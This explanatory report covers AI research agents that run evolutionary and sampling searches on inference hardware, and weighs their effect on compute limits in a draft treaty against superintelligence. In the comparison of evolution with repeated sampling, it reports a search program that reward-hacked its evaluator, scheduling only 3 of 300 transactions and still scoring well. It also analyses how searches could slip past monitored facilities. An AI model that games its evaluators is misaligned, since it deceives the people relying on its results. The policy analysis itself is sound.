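# Algorithmic improvements found by AI research agents running on inference hardware

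## Background: limits on training, permitted inference and the role of algorithms

An AI research agent is a language model that uses software tools in a loop to propose an idea, write the code, test it and revise it, with little or no human input. Researchers use such agents to look for faster code, better ways of training AI models and new algorithms. Several proposed international agreements would stop the large computations that create new AI models but would let people keep using existing models, including as research agents. People can apply an agent's findings on other computers, for example to train a better model with whatever computing power an agreement still allows.

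### Training and inference

A language model is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Training is the computation that sets or changes them. The training program runs the model on a stretch of text, compares its prediction for each next token (a word or piece of a word) with the real one, calculates which way to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves it slightly. Developers do this first on a very large body of text, which is called pre-training, and then on narrower material and tasks, which is called post-training. Inference means running the finished model to produce outputs, without changing its weights.

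Compute for training and inference is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard approximation C ≈ 6ND for training compute, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Running the model forward takes about two operations per weight per token, and calculating the corrections to the weights takes about four more. Training a model of 20 billion weights on 8 trillion tokens takes roughly 10^24 FLOP. Inference needs only the forward part, which is about 40 billion operations per token for the same model, so 10^24 FLOP of inference would produce about 25 trillion tokens.

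Training and inference share the arithmetic of the forward pass, so a chip that is good at one can usually do the other. Makers can still tune a chip for one of them. In April 2026, Google introduced one AI chip for training and another for inference (Quartz, 2026). The training chip can do more arithmetic per second and has faster links to neighbouring chips, while the inference chip has more memory bandwidth, but Vahdat notes in Google's announcement, *Our eighth generation TPUs*, that both can run various workloads. Some start-ups sell much more specialised chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, thinks these would be inefficient at pre-training if they worked at all. Its *Summary* of its verification work adds that a determined state might use them anyway.

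Training and inference differ in how much data the chips must exchange. A large training run spreads one model over thousands of chips, which must keep sending each other corrections to the weights. A model that answers questions mostly sends out text, which is tiny by comparison. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest linking 128 chips tightly to one another and giving the group an outside connection fast enough to send tokens but too slow for training. Another proposal, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, would replace the cables between server racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second, with ones that carry perhaps 100 megabytes a second. Inference would continue, but large training runs would become very slow. How long such a barrier lasts depends on how well developers learn to train over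 slow connections.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

The clearest example of the arrangement discussed here is a draft treaty by MIRI's staff, set out article by article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty aims to keep anyone from building an AI that outdoes humans at all cognitive tasks until people know how to do so safely. The United States and China would lead it, and a joint technical body would run inspections. No state has adopted it, and the drafters say the political will does not exist yet.

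| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | Free of reporting and approval |
| Training run from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report with code and data; written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site; approved techniques only |
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited; covers all further training of models older than the agreement |
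| Group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents | Must sit in a declared, monitored facility within 120 days |
| Inference on existing models | Allowed, under monitoring where the group of chips exceeds 16 H100-equivalents |

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre AI chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

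The drafters limit training FLOP because operations are easy to define and measure. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They set the ceiling slightly below the training compute of models near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is strict compared with existing law. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes two rules with higher thresholds, neither of which prohibits training: the European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to models above 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order, since rescinded, called for reports above 10^26.

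Limits on training involve chips because inspectors cannot observe computing operations directly. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that verifiable controls are easier to place on hardware than on data and algorithms, the other two main inputs to AI, because hardware is physical. It is also scarce. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, notes that only a small number of companies hold the necessary computing power. The supply chain is even more concentrated. One Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, using machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML.

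The two limits complement each other. By the drafters' figures, 16 H100s running at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. An owner of unmonitored chips could do small training runs freely, but a prohibited run would take a very long time. The separate limit on post-training addresses models already in circulation. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of them have weights that anyone can download. A treaty could hardly stop people from running those models, but it could stop large modifications to them.

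An inference-only facility is a monitored data centre whose chips may run approved models but may not train new ones. The draft by Scher and colleagues is meant to preserve services like ChatGPT, so much of the world's AI hardware could end up in this category. They concede that inspectors would find it far easier to tell whether someone is creating a new model than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. They accepted this gap because, as of August 2025, existing AIs "don't obviously seem capable enough" for their inference to speed that research much.

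### Effective compute

A FLOP limit caps the effort that goes into a model. How much capability comes out depends on the methods as well. Ho and colleagues define algorithmic progress by the compute it saves: one method is twice as good as another if it gets the same result on a benchmark with half the computation. Effective compute puts the two factors together:

E = C × A

C is physical compute in FLOP, and A is the efficiency of the methods relative to a base year. A run of 10^24 FLOP with methods three times as efficient as the base year's has an effective compute of 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

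In Ho and colleagues' statistical model, better methods make a network behave as if it had more weights and more training data. If a new design makes each weight as effective as two, and better training makes each token as effective as one and a half, then A is 2 × 1.5, or 3. Many single advances have been this large. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found a better balance between model size and amount of data. Ho and colleagues calculate that, at the scale of the largest models, this change alone cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of two to four, without new hardware.

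If A triples, a training run of about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP achieves what used to take 10^24, and the 16 unmonitored chips can do in eight months what used to take them two years. To hold E steady, the treaty's managers would have to cut both the FLOP ceiling and the permitted cluster size by the same factor, and keep cutting them as A grows. The drafters believe A grew about threefold a year in the past, which is why their text also restricts some AI research.

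A is a cruder number than the formula suggests. Ho and colleagues measured only pre-training and left out gains from prompting, fine-tuning and search. A also depends on the size of the run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimate that moving from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, which today's language models use, cut the compute needed by a factor of 352 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. At 10^16 FLOP, a decade of progress of every kind may have cut it by a factor of only 20. A method whose benefit appears or grows only in large runs is called a scale-dependent improvement. Under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, the relevant A is the one that holds at or below that ceiling, where some well-known advances may save less compute than their reputation suggests.

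### How inference could raise A

Limits on C don't stop A from growing. Until recently, people did nearly all the work of raising A, so a treaty could leave inference unrestricted with little effect on it. Anyone judging such a treaty now has to consider how far research agents running on permitted inference can raise A while C stays capped.

The 2026 conference version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that an AI able to automate much of AI development would call for controls on inference as well as training, and that these would be more invasive than the controls it proposes. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes force. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies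 asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, their letter implies that the companies are close to fully automating such research. This is a judgement by insiders rather than a measurement, but it is hard to reconcile with the assumption of August 2025.

Experiments also need compute, but the draft's thresholds give less protection than one might hope. Scher cites an analysis by his colleague Peter Barnett, which found that about half of the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less than 8 H100-equivalents to develop, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. Eight H100-equivalents is half the draft's limit on unmonitored chips, and 10^21 FLOP is a tenth of the level at which a training run must be reported. However, practitioners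 say that many ideas that work well in small tests disappoint in large ones, so identifying the good ones takes bigger experiments, which inspectors are more likely to notice.

This use of inference differs from its more familiar use in "reasoning" models, which developers have sold since late 2024 and which answer better when they work longer on a question. Ord cites estimates that ten times more inference on a task can help as much as three to ten times more pre-training, though the benefit often levels off after a few more such increases. But the extra computation has to be repeated for every question. If each answer takes a hundred times the computation, the same chips can serve only a hundredth as many copies of the model. Longer thinking also weakens training thresholds, because a model below the threshold can perform like one above it, but the size of the effect at any moment depends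 on the chips available to run the model. A better training method, by contrast, has to be found only once, and every later training run benefits, including runs by people who had no part in the search.

What the agents find falls into three kinds, and each bears on the limits differently.

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an AI chip. A faster kernel usually does the same arithmetic in less time. It leaves the number of FLOP that a model needs unchanged, so a ceiling in FLOP binds as tightly as before. The limit on chips is what loosens. If better kernels raised the 16 H100s from 50 to 75 per cent of their peak speed, the two-year run would take 16 months. (Counted in chip-hours instead of FLOP, the same gain would show up in A.)

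A training recipe is the set of choices developers make when training a model: its architecture, the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights), the data and the schedule. Better recipes raise A directly, as DeepMind's rebalancing did. Under the draft, nobody could lawfully use a new recipe in a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP until the technical body had added it to the approved list. Inspectors would not monitor runs below 10^22 FLOP.

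Here, a new algorithm means a new procedure for a general problem in mathematics or computing, such as multiplying two matrices in fewer steps or packing jobs onto machines with less waste. Most such algorithms are irrelevant to AI training, but a few are relevant. Training consists largely of matrix multiplication, so a method that computes the same product in fewer operations would lower the FLOP count of every training run that could use it.

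## How an automated search for better algorithms works

Research agents find faster kernels, better training recipes and new algorithms in much the same way. A language model writes a candidate, which is one version of the program that the researchers want to improve. An automatic test, called an evaluator, runs the candidate and scores it. The system stores the good candidates and shows the model some of them when requesting the next one. Most of these systems are evolutionary searches, which keep a population of programs and have a model alter the better ones. The best known is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025.

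### One cycle of the search

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, give the core of the loop in a few lines of code. With the start and finish added, it looks roughly like this:

```
archive = {starting program and its score}
repeat until the budget runs out or the score is good enough:
    parent, examples = sample(archive)
    prompt = task + parent + examples + their scores
    edit   = model(prompt)
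    child  = apply(edit, parent)
    score  = evaluator(child)
    if child is valid: add child and score to archive
return the best program in archive
```

The user first describes the problem and supplies a starting program, which can be crude as long as it runs. The user also marks which parts of the code the model may change.

The next component is the evaluator, a function that takes a program and returns one or more numbers. For a problem in pure mathematics, it may only have to check that an object is valid and measure its size, which takes seconds. For a training recipe, it may have to train a model and test it, and training is forbidden at an inference-only facility. AlphaEvolve can put candidates through a series of harder and harder tests, so that weak ones fail before they use much compute. People still do most of the work of deciding what to measure. According to *Intentmaking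 and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, subject experts spent many months discovering constraints they had left out and adjusting the scoring until the system produced valid solutions.

The automatic part starts when the system picks a parent program from the archive, usually a high-scoring one, and a few other programs as inspiration. It puts them into a prompt with their scores. Novikov and colleagues give the example of improving an image classifier. The prompt contains an earlier program with 79.6 per cent accuracy, the current one with 86.2 per cent, and an instruction to propose a new idea. The model's response describes the network as too small, then lists edits that add layers and swap the optimiser. Each edit gives the exact lines to replace and their replacements.

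The system applies the edits, runs the new program and stores it with its score. Many edits lower the score. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Fine-Tuning*, ran OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, on 371 tasks with a large open model. After removing errors and overlong outputs, they had about 157,000 edits, of which 39 per cent raised the parent program's score, 19 per cent left it unchanged and 41 per cent lowered it. The search makes progress by accumulating edits that raise the score. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the program with which AlphaEvolve found its new matrix-multiplication methods took 15 successive mutations.

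### A worked example

Online bin packing is easy to follow by hand. Items arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the next item is known. The aim is to use few bins. Suppose each bin holds 10 units and the evaluator has two test lists, (5, 6, 3, 4, 2) and (6, 5, 4, 5). Each list adds up to 20, so any rule needs at least four bins across the two lists. Except where noted in the table, a rule chooses among the open bins with enough space and opens a new one only when there are none.

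| Generation | Rule for placing an item | Bins, list 1 | Bins, list 2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fullest bin | 3 | 2 | Starting program |
| 1 | First bin, whether or not the item fits | 1 | 1 | Invalid, discarded |
| 1 | Emptiest bin | 2 | 3 | Kept |
| 2 | A bin that the item fills exactly, otherwise the emptiest | 2 | 2 | Best possible, stop |

On the first list, the starting rule puts the 3 on top of the 6 and the 4 on top of the 5. This leaves a gap of 1 in each bin, so the 2 needs a third bin. The first child in generation 1 would have had the best score if the evaluator had counted only bins. The second child fixes the first list but fails on the second, where it puts the 4 on top of the 5 and leaves no room for the last item. It uses five bins in total, the same as its parent, so a search that kept only strict improvements would have discarded it. With both rules in the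 prompt, the model can combine them.

A real search produced a similar result. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) started their system from the fullest-bin rule. Several of the better rules it found use the fullest bin only when the item fits very tightly, and otherwise usually choose a bin with more free space.

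### Keeping the search from getting stuck

A search that always edits its best program soon runs out of small changes that help. One that picks parents at random wastes most of its attempts. ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, handles this with a formula. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, give each program a weight

w = σ(λ(F − M)) × 1/(1 + N)

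and choose parents in proportion to it. F is the program's score, M is the median score, N is the number of children the program already has, and λ sets how much the score counts. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 for very poor programs to 1 for very good ones. A median program with no children has a weight of 0.5. An excellent program that already has four children has a weight of about 0.2, so the search turns to the untried one more often. In their tests, always editing the best program gave quick gains and then a plateau, while the weighted rule went on improving. Starting afresh from the original program each time did worst.

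Dividing the population into islands that evolve separately also keeps one dead end from derailing the whole search. Every four hours, FunSearch (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023) erases the worse half of its islands and restarts each from the best program on a surviving island, so promising lines run for longer. However, each island gets only part of the search budget.

A diversity archive keeps programs because they are different as well as because they are good. In a common design, MAP-Elites, the archive is a grid whose cells stand for traits, and each cell keeps its best program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of these traits. AlphaEvolve combines ideas from MAP-Elites with islands. FunSearch instead groups programs by their scores on each test input, which would put the two five-bin rules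 above in separate groups. Novikov and colleagues also found that optimizing for several metrics at once often improved results on the one they cared about, perhaps because the prompts then contained more varied programs.

Cheap and strong models complement each other. AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many candidates quickly and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro to produce occasional better ones. ShinkaEvolve draws on models from several companies, tracks how much each one's edits improve on the parent program, and calls the more productive models more often. Lange and colleagues describe the benefit over using the models equally as slight in one place and significant in another, so it is probably modest. Model quality matters more. AlphaEvolve's results improved steadily with better models, so the date of an agreement matters, because the later it takes effect, the stronger the models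 people may go on using for searches.

Models also tend to repeat themselves, and each repeat uses up an evaluation. ShinkaEvolve converts the code of every new candidate into a list of numbers that reflects its content, then compares it with the programs already on the island. If the similarity is above 0.95, a second model judges whether the candidate is meaningfully different. The similarity filter helped a great deal, but adding the second model helped very little. The published curves for all these ShinkaEvolve comparisons come from one problem, packing circles into a square, so they are weak evidence for other kinds of search.

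### From FunSearch to agents that form hypotheses

| | FunSearch (2023) | AlphaEvolve (May 2025) | ShinkaEvolve (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model rewrites | One function, 10–20 lines of Python | Whole files, hundreds of lines, any language | Marked parts of a program |
| Candidates per search | Around a million | Thousands | 150 for circle packing |
| Language model | One small, fast model | A fast and a strong Gemini model | A changing mix from several companies |
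| Evaluation of one candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one ordinary processor | Hours, on many AI chips if necessary | Up to training a small language model |
| Code | Published in part | Closed | Open source |

FunSearch needed many attempts because its model had little information about the problem. Romera-Paredes and colleagues regarded the model as a source of varied, working code with an occasional interesting idea, and relied on selection to keep the best programs. Their hardest result, a record-size set of points in eight dimensions with no three in a line, appeared in only 4 of 140 runs.

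Two systems from 2024, EoH and ReEvo, got more out of each attempt. EoH evolves a plain-language idea alongside each program, while ReEvo has the model compare two programs and write down what would improve them (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, 2026). AlphaEvolve then used much stronger models and longer prompts. Peran and colleagues complain that outsiders cannot reproduce its industrial results, which depend on Google's own infrastructure. The method, however, is easy to copy. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems, so an agreement could not rely on only a few companies having the search software.

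Some agents from 2026 work more like human researchers. *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) describes one that writes down a hypothesis, predicts the score, changes the code, runs the test and explains any difference from the prediction. It gets a report on each test case instead of a single total, so it can see, for example, that a change helped 40 cases and hurt 12. When it stalls, a second agent suggests an unfamiliar way of looking at the problem. When given the task of finding recurring patterns in DNA, the system wrote a program that beat a standard tool and ran eleven times as fast.

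Smith then tested which parts of the system mattered. He ran ten versions ten times each, with 15 scored attempts per run, all on the same model. As a baseline for comparison, he took the best of 15 single attempts, each made by a fresh agent. Seven of the ten versions failed to beat it. The full system averaged 0.79, against an expected 0.85 for the best of 15 single attempts, and used 111 million tokens per run, compared with about 15 million for the single attempts. A bare prompt with the problem, the scoring interface, the baseline program and the last attempt did best, at 0.89. Its lead disappeared on separate genomic data, where the best programs from the full system, the bare prompt and the single attempts all scored between 0.874 and 0.877.

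It is unclear whether detailed feedback helps. Replacing the case-by-case reports with a single number raised the full system's score and lowered that of a simpler loop, but both changes were too small for ten runs to detect reliably. Smith concludes that such agents sample and recombine what training has already put into their weights, and that the rest of the improvement comes from selection. Results from one model on one problem can't support so general a claim, but the experiment does show that an elaborate research routine can cost several times as much as a simpler one without improving the results.

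### Evolution against repeated sampling

If single attempts do so well, keeping an archive and choosing parents may not be worthwhile. The simplest alternative is to send the model the same task description thousands of times and keep the best program.

*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), a study from IBM Research, compared three evolutionary systems, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, on five tasks using the same model, GPT-5 mini. Each system ran 40 separate times on each task, with 200 candidates per run. Most papers report only one to three runs, and the ranking often changed when all 40 were counted. On a task about sending data cheaply between cloud regions, EvoX ranked last based on one run but first based on 40. The best way to divide a fixed budget into runs also varied. With a tenth of the full budget on one scheduling task, EvoX did best with four long runs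 and OpenEvolve with 36 short ones. A single run is therefore weak evidence that one system searches better than another.

In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), Oved, Pony and colleagues replayed 600 such runs and counted tokens instead of candidates. An evolutionary prompt includes the parent and part of the archive, and it grows as the search goes on. Each evolved candidate used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while each independent one used 4,000 to 6,000. Earlier comparisons had usually given both methods the same number of candidates, so plain sampling got about a sixth of the computation. The table shows the best evolved score divided by the best sampled score, with the range across the three systems.

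| Task | Tokens per evolved candidate, relative to a sampled one | Score ratio, equal candidates | Score ratio, equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem (spreading points out in a triangle) | 6.0 | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Circle packing | 4.6 | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Data transfer between clouds | 5.8 | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Transaction scheduling | 7.2 | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
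| Scheduling of language-model servers | 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At equal token cost, evolution led by 5 per cent or less in 11 of the 15 pairings of system and task, and was slightly behind in one. It had a clear lead, of 23 to 28 per cent, only on the Heilbronn problem, where many small edits can keep improving a good arrangement.

Counting tokens lowers evolution's average lead from 9 to 7 per cent, a smaller effect than the paper's title suggests. Checking the winning programs made a much bigger difference in transaction scheduling. AdaEvolve had seemed to beat sampling fivefold there, but its best program scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, and the evaluator accepted it. This is reward hacking, or scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the test. With such programs removed, the lead was 2 per cent.

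Oved and colleagues treat evolution's margins over independent sampling as lower bounds. They had only enough independent samples to compare the two at budgets of up to 28 to 48 million tokens, about a fifth of what the evolutionary runs had used. At that point sampling had nearly stopped improving on most tasks and evolution had not. A small percentage can also be a large difference in practice. AlphaEvolve set a record for packing 26 circles by raising the total of their radii by only 0.07 per cent, from 2.6340 to 2.6358, so a 4 per cent lead on such a problem separates a record from an ordinary solution.

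For everyday engineering problems, though, sending a model many requests and scoring the results with a good evaluator seems to achieve most of what an evolutionary search does. A rule aimed at evolutionary software would miss this approach. From inside a data centre, the requests would look like any customer's requests for code, and the evaluator could run somewhere else.

### Searches that change the weights

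All the searches described so far leave the model's weights fixed. The system stores what it learns in the archive or the prompt, so the model is used only for inference. Of the twelve earlier systems that Lee and colleagues list, ten work this way. The other two, ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover, also train the model during the search.

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, explain how TTT-Discover works. In each of 50 rounds, the model makes 512 attempts at one problem, starting from earlier solutions. The evaluator scores them, and the system adjusts the weights to make attempts like the best ones more likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning would raise the average score, but a discovery needs only one excellent result. TTT-Discover therefore maximises

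J = log E[e^(βR)]

where R is an attempt's score, E is the average over attempts, and β controls how strongly the best attempts dominate. With β at 100, a score of 1.05 counts about 148 times as much as a score of 1.00. The system adjusts β as it goes, because a high value makes early training unstable.

The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open model with about 120 billion weights, and report new records on almost every problem they tried. Earlier AI records on such problems needed closed frontier models. They also gave OpenEvolve the same model and the same 25,600 attempts, but a limit on text length cut off many of OpenEvolve's answers, so the comparison overstates TTT-Discover's advantage.

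This kind of search counts as training under the definition, so an inference-only facility would have to forbid it. It also takes very little compute. At about 19,000 tokens per attempt, a full search uses some 490 million tokens. Even if every token involves all 120 billion weights, the approximation C ≈ 6ND gives about 3.5 × 10^20 FLOP, or about a third of one per cent of the draft agreement's limit on post-training. By the drafters' figures, 16 unmonitored H100s could do that much arithmetic in six hours, though generating the attempts would take longer because chips produce text at well below their peak speed. A ban inside monitored facilities would therefore move such searches elsewhere without stopping them.

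Newer designs train only a small part of the system. In *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), a small model learns during the search which changes to suggest, and a larger model with fixed weights writes the code. *HarnessTTT* (2026) similarly trains one model to write the instructions and tools for another with fixed weights. The large model could run as ordinary inference in a monitored facility, while the small one runs on a few chips outside it.

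Weight updates may not be necessary. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) presents a system that keeps the weights fixed and continually rewrites an external memory of what the search has tried and how each attempt scored. Its developers report that this is more efficient than training during the search. If that holds across many problems, strictly enforcing fixed weights at a facility would slow these searches very little.

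## What a search costs and which part of it is inference

A search spends computing power on two things. A language model proposes candidates, which is inference. An evaluator then tests them, which can mean anything from a few seconds of timing to weeks of training. For N candidates, the cost is

cost = N × (p + t)

where p is the average cost of proposing a candidate and t is the average cost of testing one. An inference-only facility can always supply p. Whether the whole search fits inside it depends on t.

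Some developers already budget separately for inference and testing. *Relay, Don't Route* (2026), which divides a search between a cheap model and a strong one, caps the money spent on the models, and it also caps the number of calls because every call produces another program to test.

### What the tests need

To test a candidate kernel, the evaluator compiles it, checks that its output is correct and times it on the type of chip it is meant for. This takes seconds on one chip and changes no weights. The evaluator can time even a kernel useful only in training by running it on random numbers, without training a model. A facility that allows only approved models on its chips might still block the test, because the candidate is new code. In that case, one of the 16 H100s that the draft agreement leaves unmonitored would be enough to run it.

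Testing combinatorial algorithms, such as the bin-packing rules above, usually requires no AI chips. FunSearch typically ran 15 copies of its model on AI chips and 150 evaluators on ordinary processors. Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose this split because a test can take minutes and ordinary processors are cheap. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve's work on mathematics problems, where every test has a fixed time allowance, so processor hours rise in proportion to the number of model calls. The draft's limits apply to AI chips, so they don't restrict this kind of testing, however long it takes.

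The only direct way to test a training recipe is to train a model with it, and the cost of doing so varies widely. Autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, allows five minutes per experiment on a small model. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) used agents to search for ways to post-train a model of 30 billion weights. Each test required weeks of training on H200s, a successor to the H100. They estimate that a test cost very roughly a thousand times as much as one on a model the size of GPT-2 (124 million weights). They ran eight candidates at a time, for four rounds.

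Some searches outside AI research also need training. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2026), Google's search system wrote programs that predict activity in the brain of a larval zebrafish. The best are small neural networks that train in under two hours on a single T4, a modest older chip. An inference-only facility would have to refuse these tests too, although they have nothing to do with superintelligence.

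### A worked budget

Suppose a recipe search tries 10,000 candidates. The model that proposes them has 100 billion active weights (those it uses for any one token). Proposing each candidate takes 20,000 tokens. Each test is five minutes of training on one H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second.

| | FLOP per candidate | FLOP for 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
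| Proposing (inference) | 4 × 10^15 | 4 × 10^19 |
| Testing (training) | 1.2 × 10^17 | 1.2 × 10^21 |

The figure of 20,000 tokens per candidate is realistic for an evolutionary search. In the runs that Oved and colleagues replayed, 8,000 candidates used 194 million tokens on average, or about 24,000 per candidate. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026), which covers 121 runs of four open systems, gives about 2.2 million tokens for a typical run of 100 programs, or 22,000 per program.

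On these assumptions, testing takes 30 times as much arithmetic as proposing, so an inference-only facility could supply only about 3 per cent of the total. But the tests would not be hard to run elsewhere, since they add up to 833 chip-hours, which 16 unmonitored H100s would finish in just over two days.

The gap between testing and proposing is smaller in money. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the tests cost about $2,100. The small models listed in *AgenticEvolve* (2026) cost $0.15 per million tokens read and up to $0.60 per million written, so proposing would cost between $30 and $120. With a frontier model, proposing could easily cost more than $1,000.

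How much of a search is inference depends on the kind of search. If the 10,000 candidates were kernels and each needed ten seconds on a chip, testing would take 28 chip-hours and no training. A search for a packing rule would need no AI chips beyond those running the model. So a ban on training inside the facility would stop the testing of training recipes there but would not affect most other searches.

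### Counting test runs singly or together

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, monitoring starts at 10^22 FLOP. One five-minute test uses about 1/80,000 of that amount, and all 10,000 tests together use about an eighth of it.

Counting each run separately makes sense because the threshold is meant to limit how capable a single model can become, and 10,000 small models, each discarded after five minutes, don't add up to a capable one. But the search produces a recipe, and the recipe's quality depends on the total amount of testing, which a limit on single runs doesn't restrict. Sixteen H100s could run about 1.7 million five-minute tests a year, enough for 168 searches of this size, and every run would be far below the threshold.

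Even if its tests were counted together, this one search would stay below the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP. Counting runs together would matter more at the next stage, when researchers check whether the winners hold up in larger runs. If they trained ten finalists at 10^21 FLOP each, 16 H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed could finish all ten runs in 18 days. None of these runs would have to be reported if counted separately, but together they would reach the threshold.

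It is hard to decide which runs to count together. A rule that added up everything a cluster trained in a year would be simple, but 16 busy H100s would cross 10^22 FLOP in the same 18 days whatever they were training, so the rule would mean monitoring nearly every university-sized cluster. A rule that added up only the runs of one research project would be fairer, but someone would have to see the code, and a developer could evade the rule by dividing the project among several owners. The project rule seems worth having for the larger confirmation runs, which are few and take days. It would be nearly impossible to enforce for five-minute tests.

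### What published searches have cost

| Search | Candidates or calls | Model | Testing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch, a construction in pure mathematics | 2,000,000 programs | 15 A100 chips for two days | Five servers with ordinary processors | $800–1,400 in all |
| AlphaEvolve, methods for playing board and card games | About 6,400 programs | 850 million tokens | Ordinary processors | About $5,400 for the model |
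| *The Little Scientist*, finding patterns in DNA | About 2,100 calls | 229 million tokens | One server with two processor cores | A few hundred dollars, plus $21 for the server |

The FunSearch figure, from the supplement by Romera-Paredes and colleagues, estimates the cost of generating two million programs with StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion weights. StarCoder never found the full construction in their five runs, though its partial results still improved on the previous record. Google's Codey, the model they normally used, found the full construction in two runs out of five. Finding the full construction therefore probably cost more than a single run.

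The AlphaEvolve search in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) used about 130,000 tokens per candidate, more than six times the number assumed in the worked budget. At that rate, generating 10,000 candidates with a model that has 100 billion active weights would take less than 3 × 10^20 FLOP, so in a recipe search, proposing candidates would still take much less compute than testing them.

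The search in *The Little Scientist* and the FunSearch search three years earlier differ in dollar cost by a factor of perhaps three to five. Smith compares the newer search's 2,100 calls with FunSearch's two million programs, and presents the roughly thousandfold difference as a gain in efficiency, but calls and programs are not comparable units. A FunSearch program was a short function from a small, fast model, while one of Smith's calls was a whole working session in which an agent read its notes, planned, wrote code and ran a quick test, using 106,000 tokens on average.

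The tasks also differ. FunSearch was building a mathematical set whose largest possible size was known, and its evaluator could measure each attempt exactly. Smith's agents had to beat an existing tool's average score at finding DNA patterns. They also used a much newer model, GLM-4.7, which probably mattered more than the scientific routine, given how well single attempts did in Smith's experiments.

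The difference in the number of tests is more informative. Only about 300 of the versions produced by Smith's 2,100 calls were fully evaluated. If better models need hundreds of tests where older ones needed a million, searches with expensive tests become affordable, and recipe searches have the most expensive tests.

The cost of proposing candidates is falling independently of the cost of testing them. *TurboEvolve* (2026) asks the model for several candidates in one call, so that it reads the shared background only once. Averaged over 16 pairings of task and model, this cut the cost of model calls by 71 per cent for the same number of tests. Such savings don't reduce t, so in a recipe search training becomes an even larger share of the total cost.

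### Cheaper tests

A proxy is a test that uses little compute and stands in for the one the researcher cares about. The five-minute training run is a proxy, using about an eight-millionth of the compute of the largest run the draft allows. It may therefore show no benefit from an improvement that depends on scale and a large benefit from a trick that helps only tiny models.

Smith's search wasted inference on a poor proxy. Its first evaluator used 12 artificial DNA profiles, and good scores on them did not reliably predict good performance on real data. The agents used 97.6 million tokens in this phase, more than 40% of the total, and the last 49 runs produced no improvement. After Smith switched to real data and repaired the feedback, the search took ten days to reach its best score.

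A good proxy also becomes less reliable as a search tries more candidates, because the top score is more likely to belong to a program that exploits the proxy. In one of Smith's later runs, the score the agent was trying to raise kept climbing, while the program's score on separate genomic data rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699. The loop didn't cause this, since the highest scorer in a pool of 114 independent attempts also failed on the separate data.

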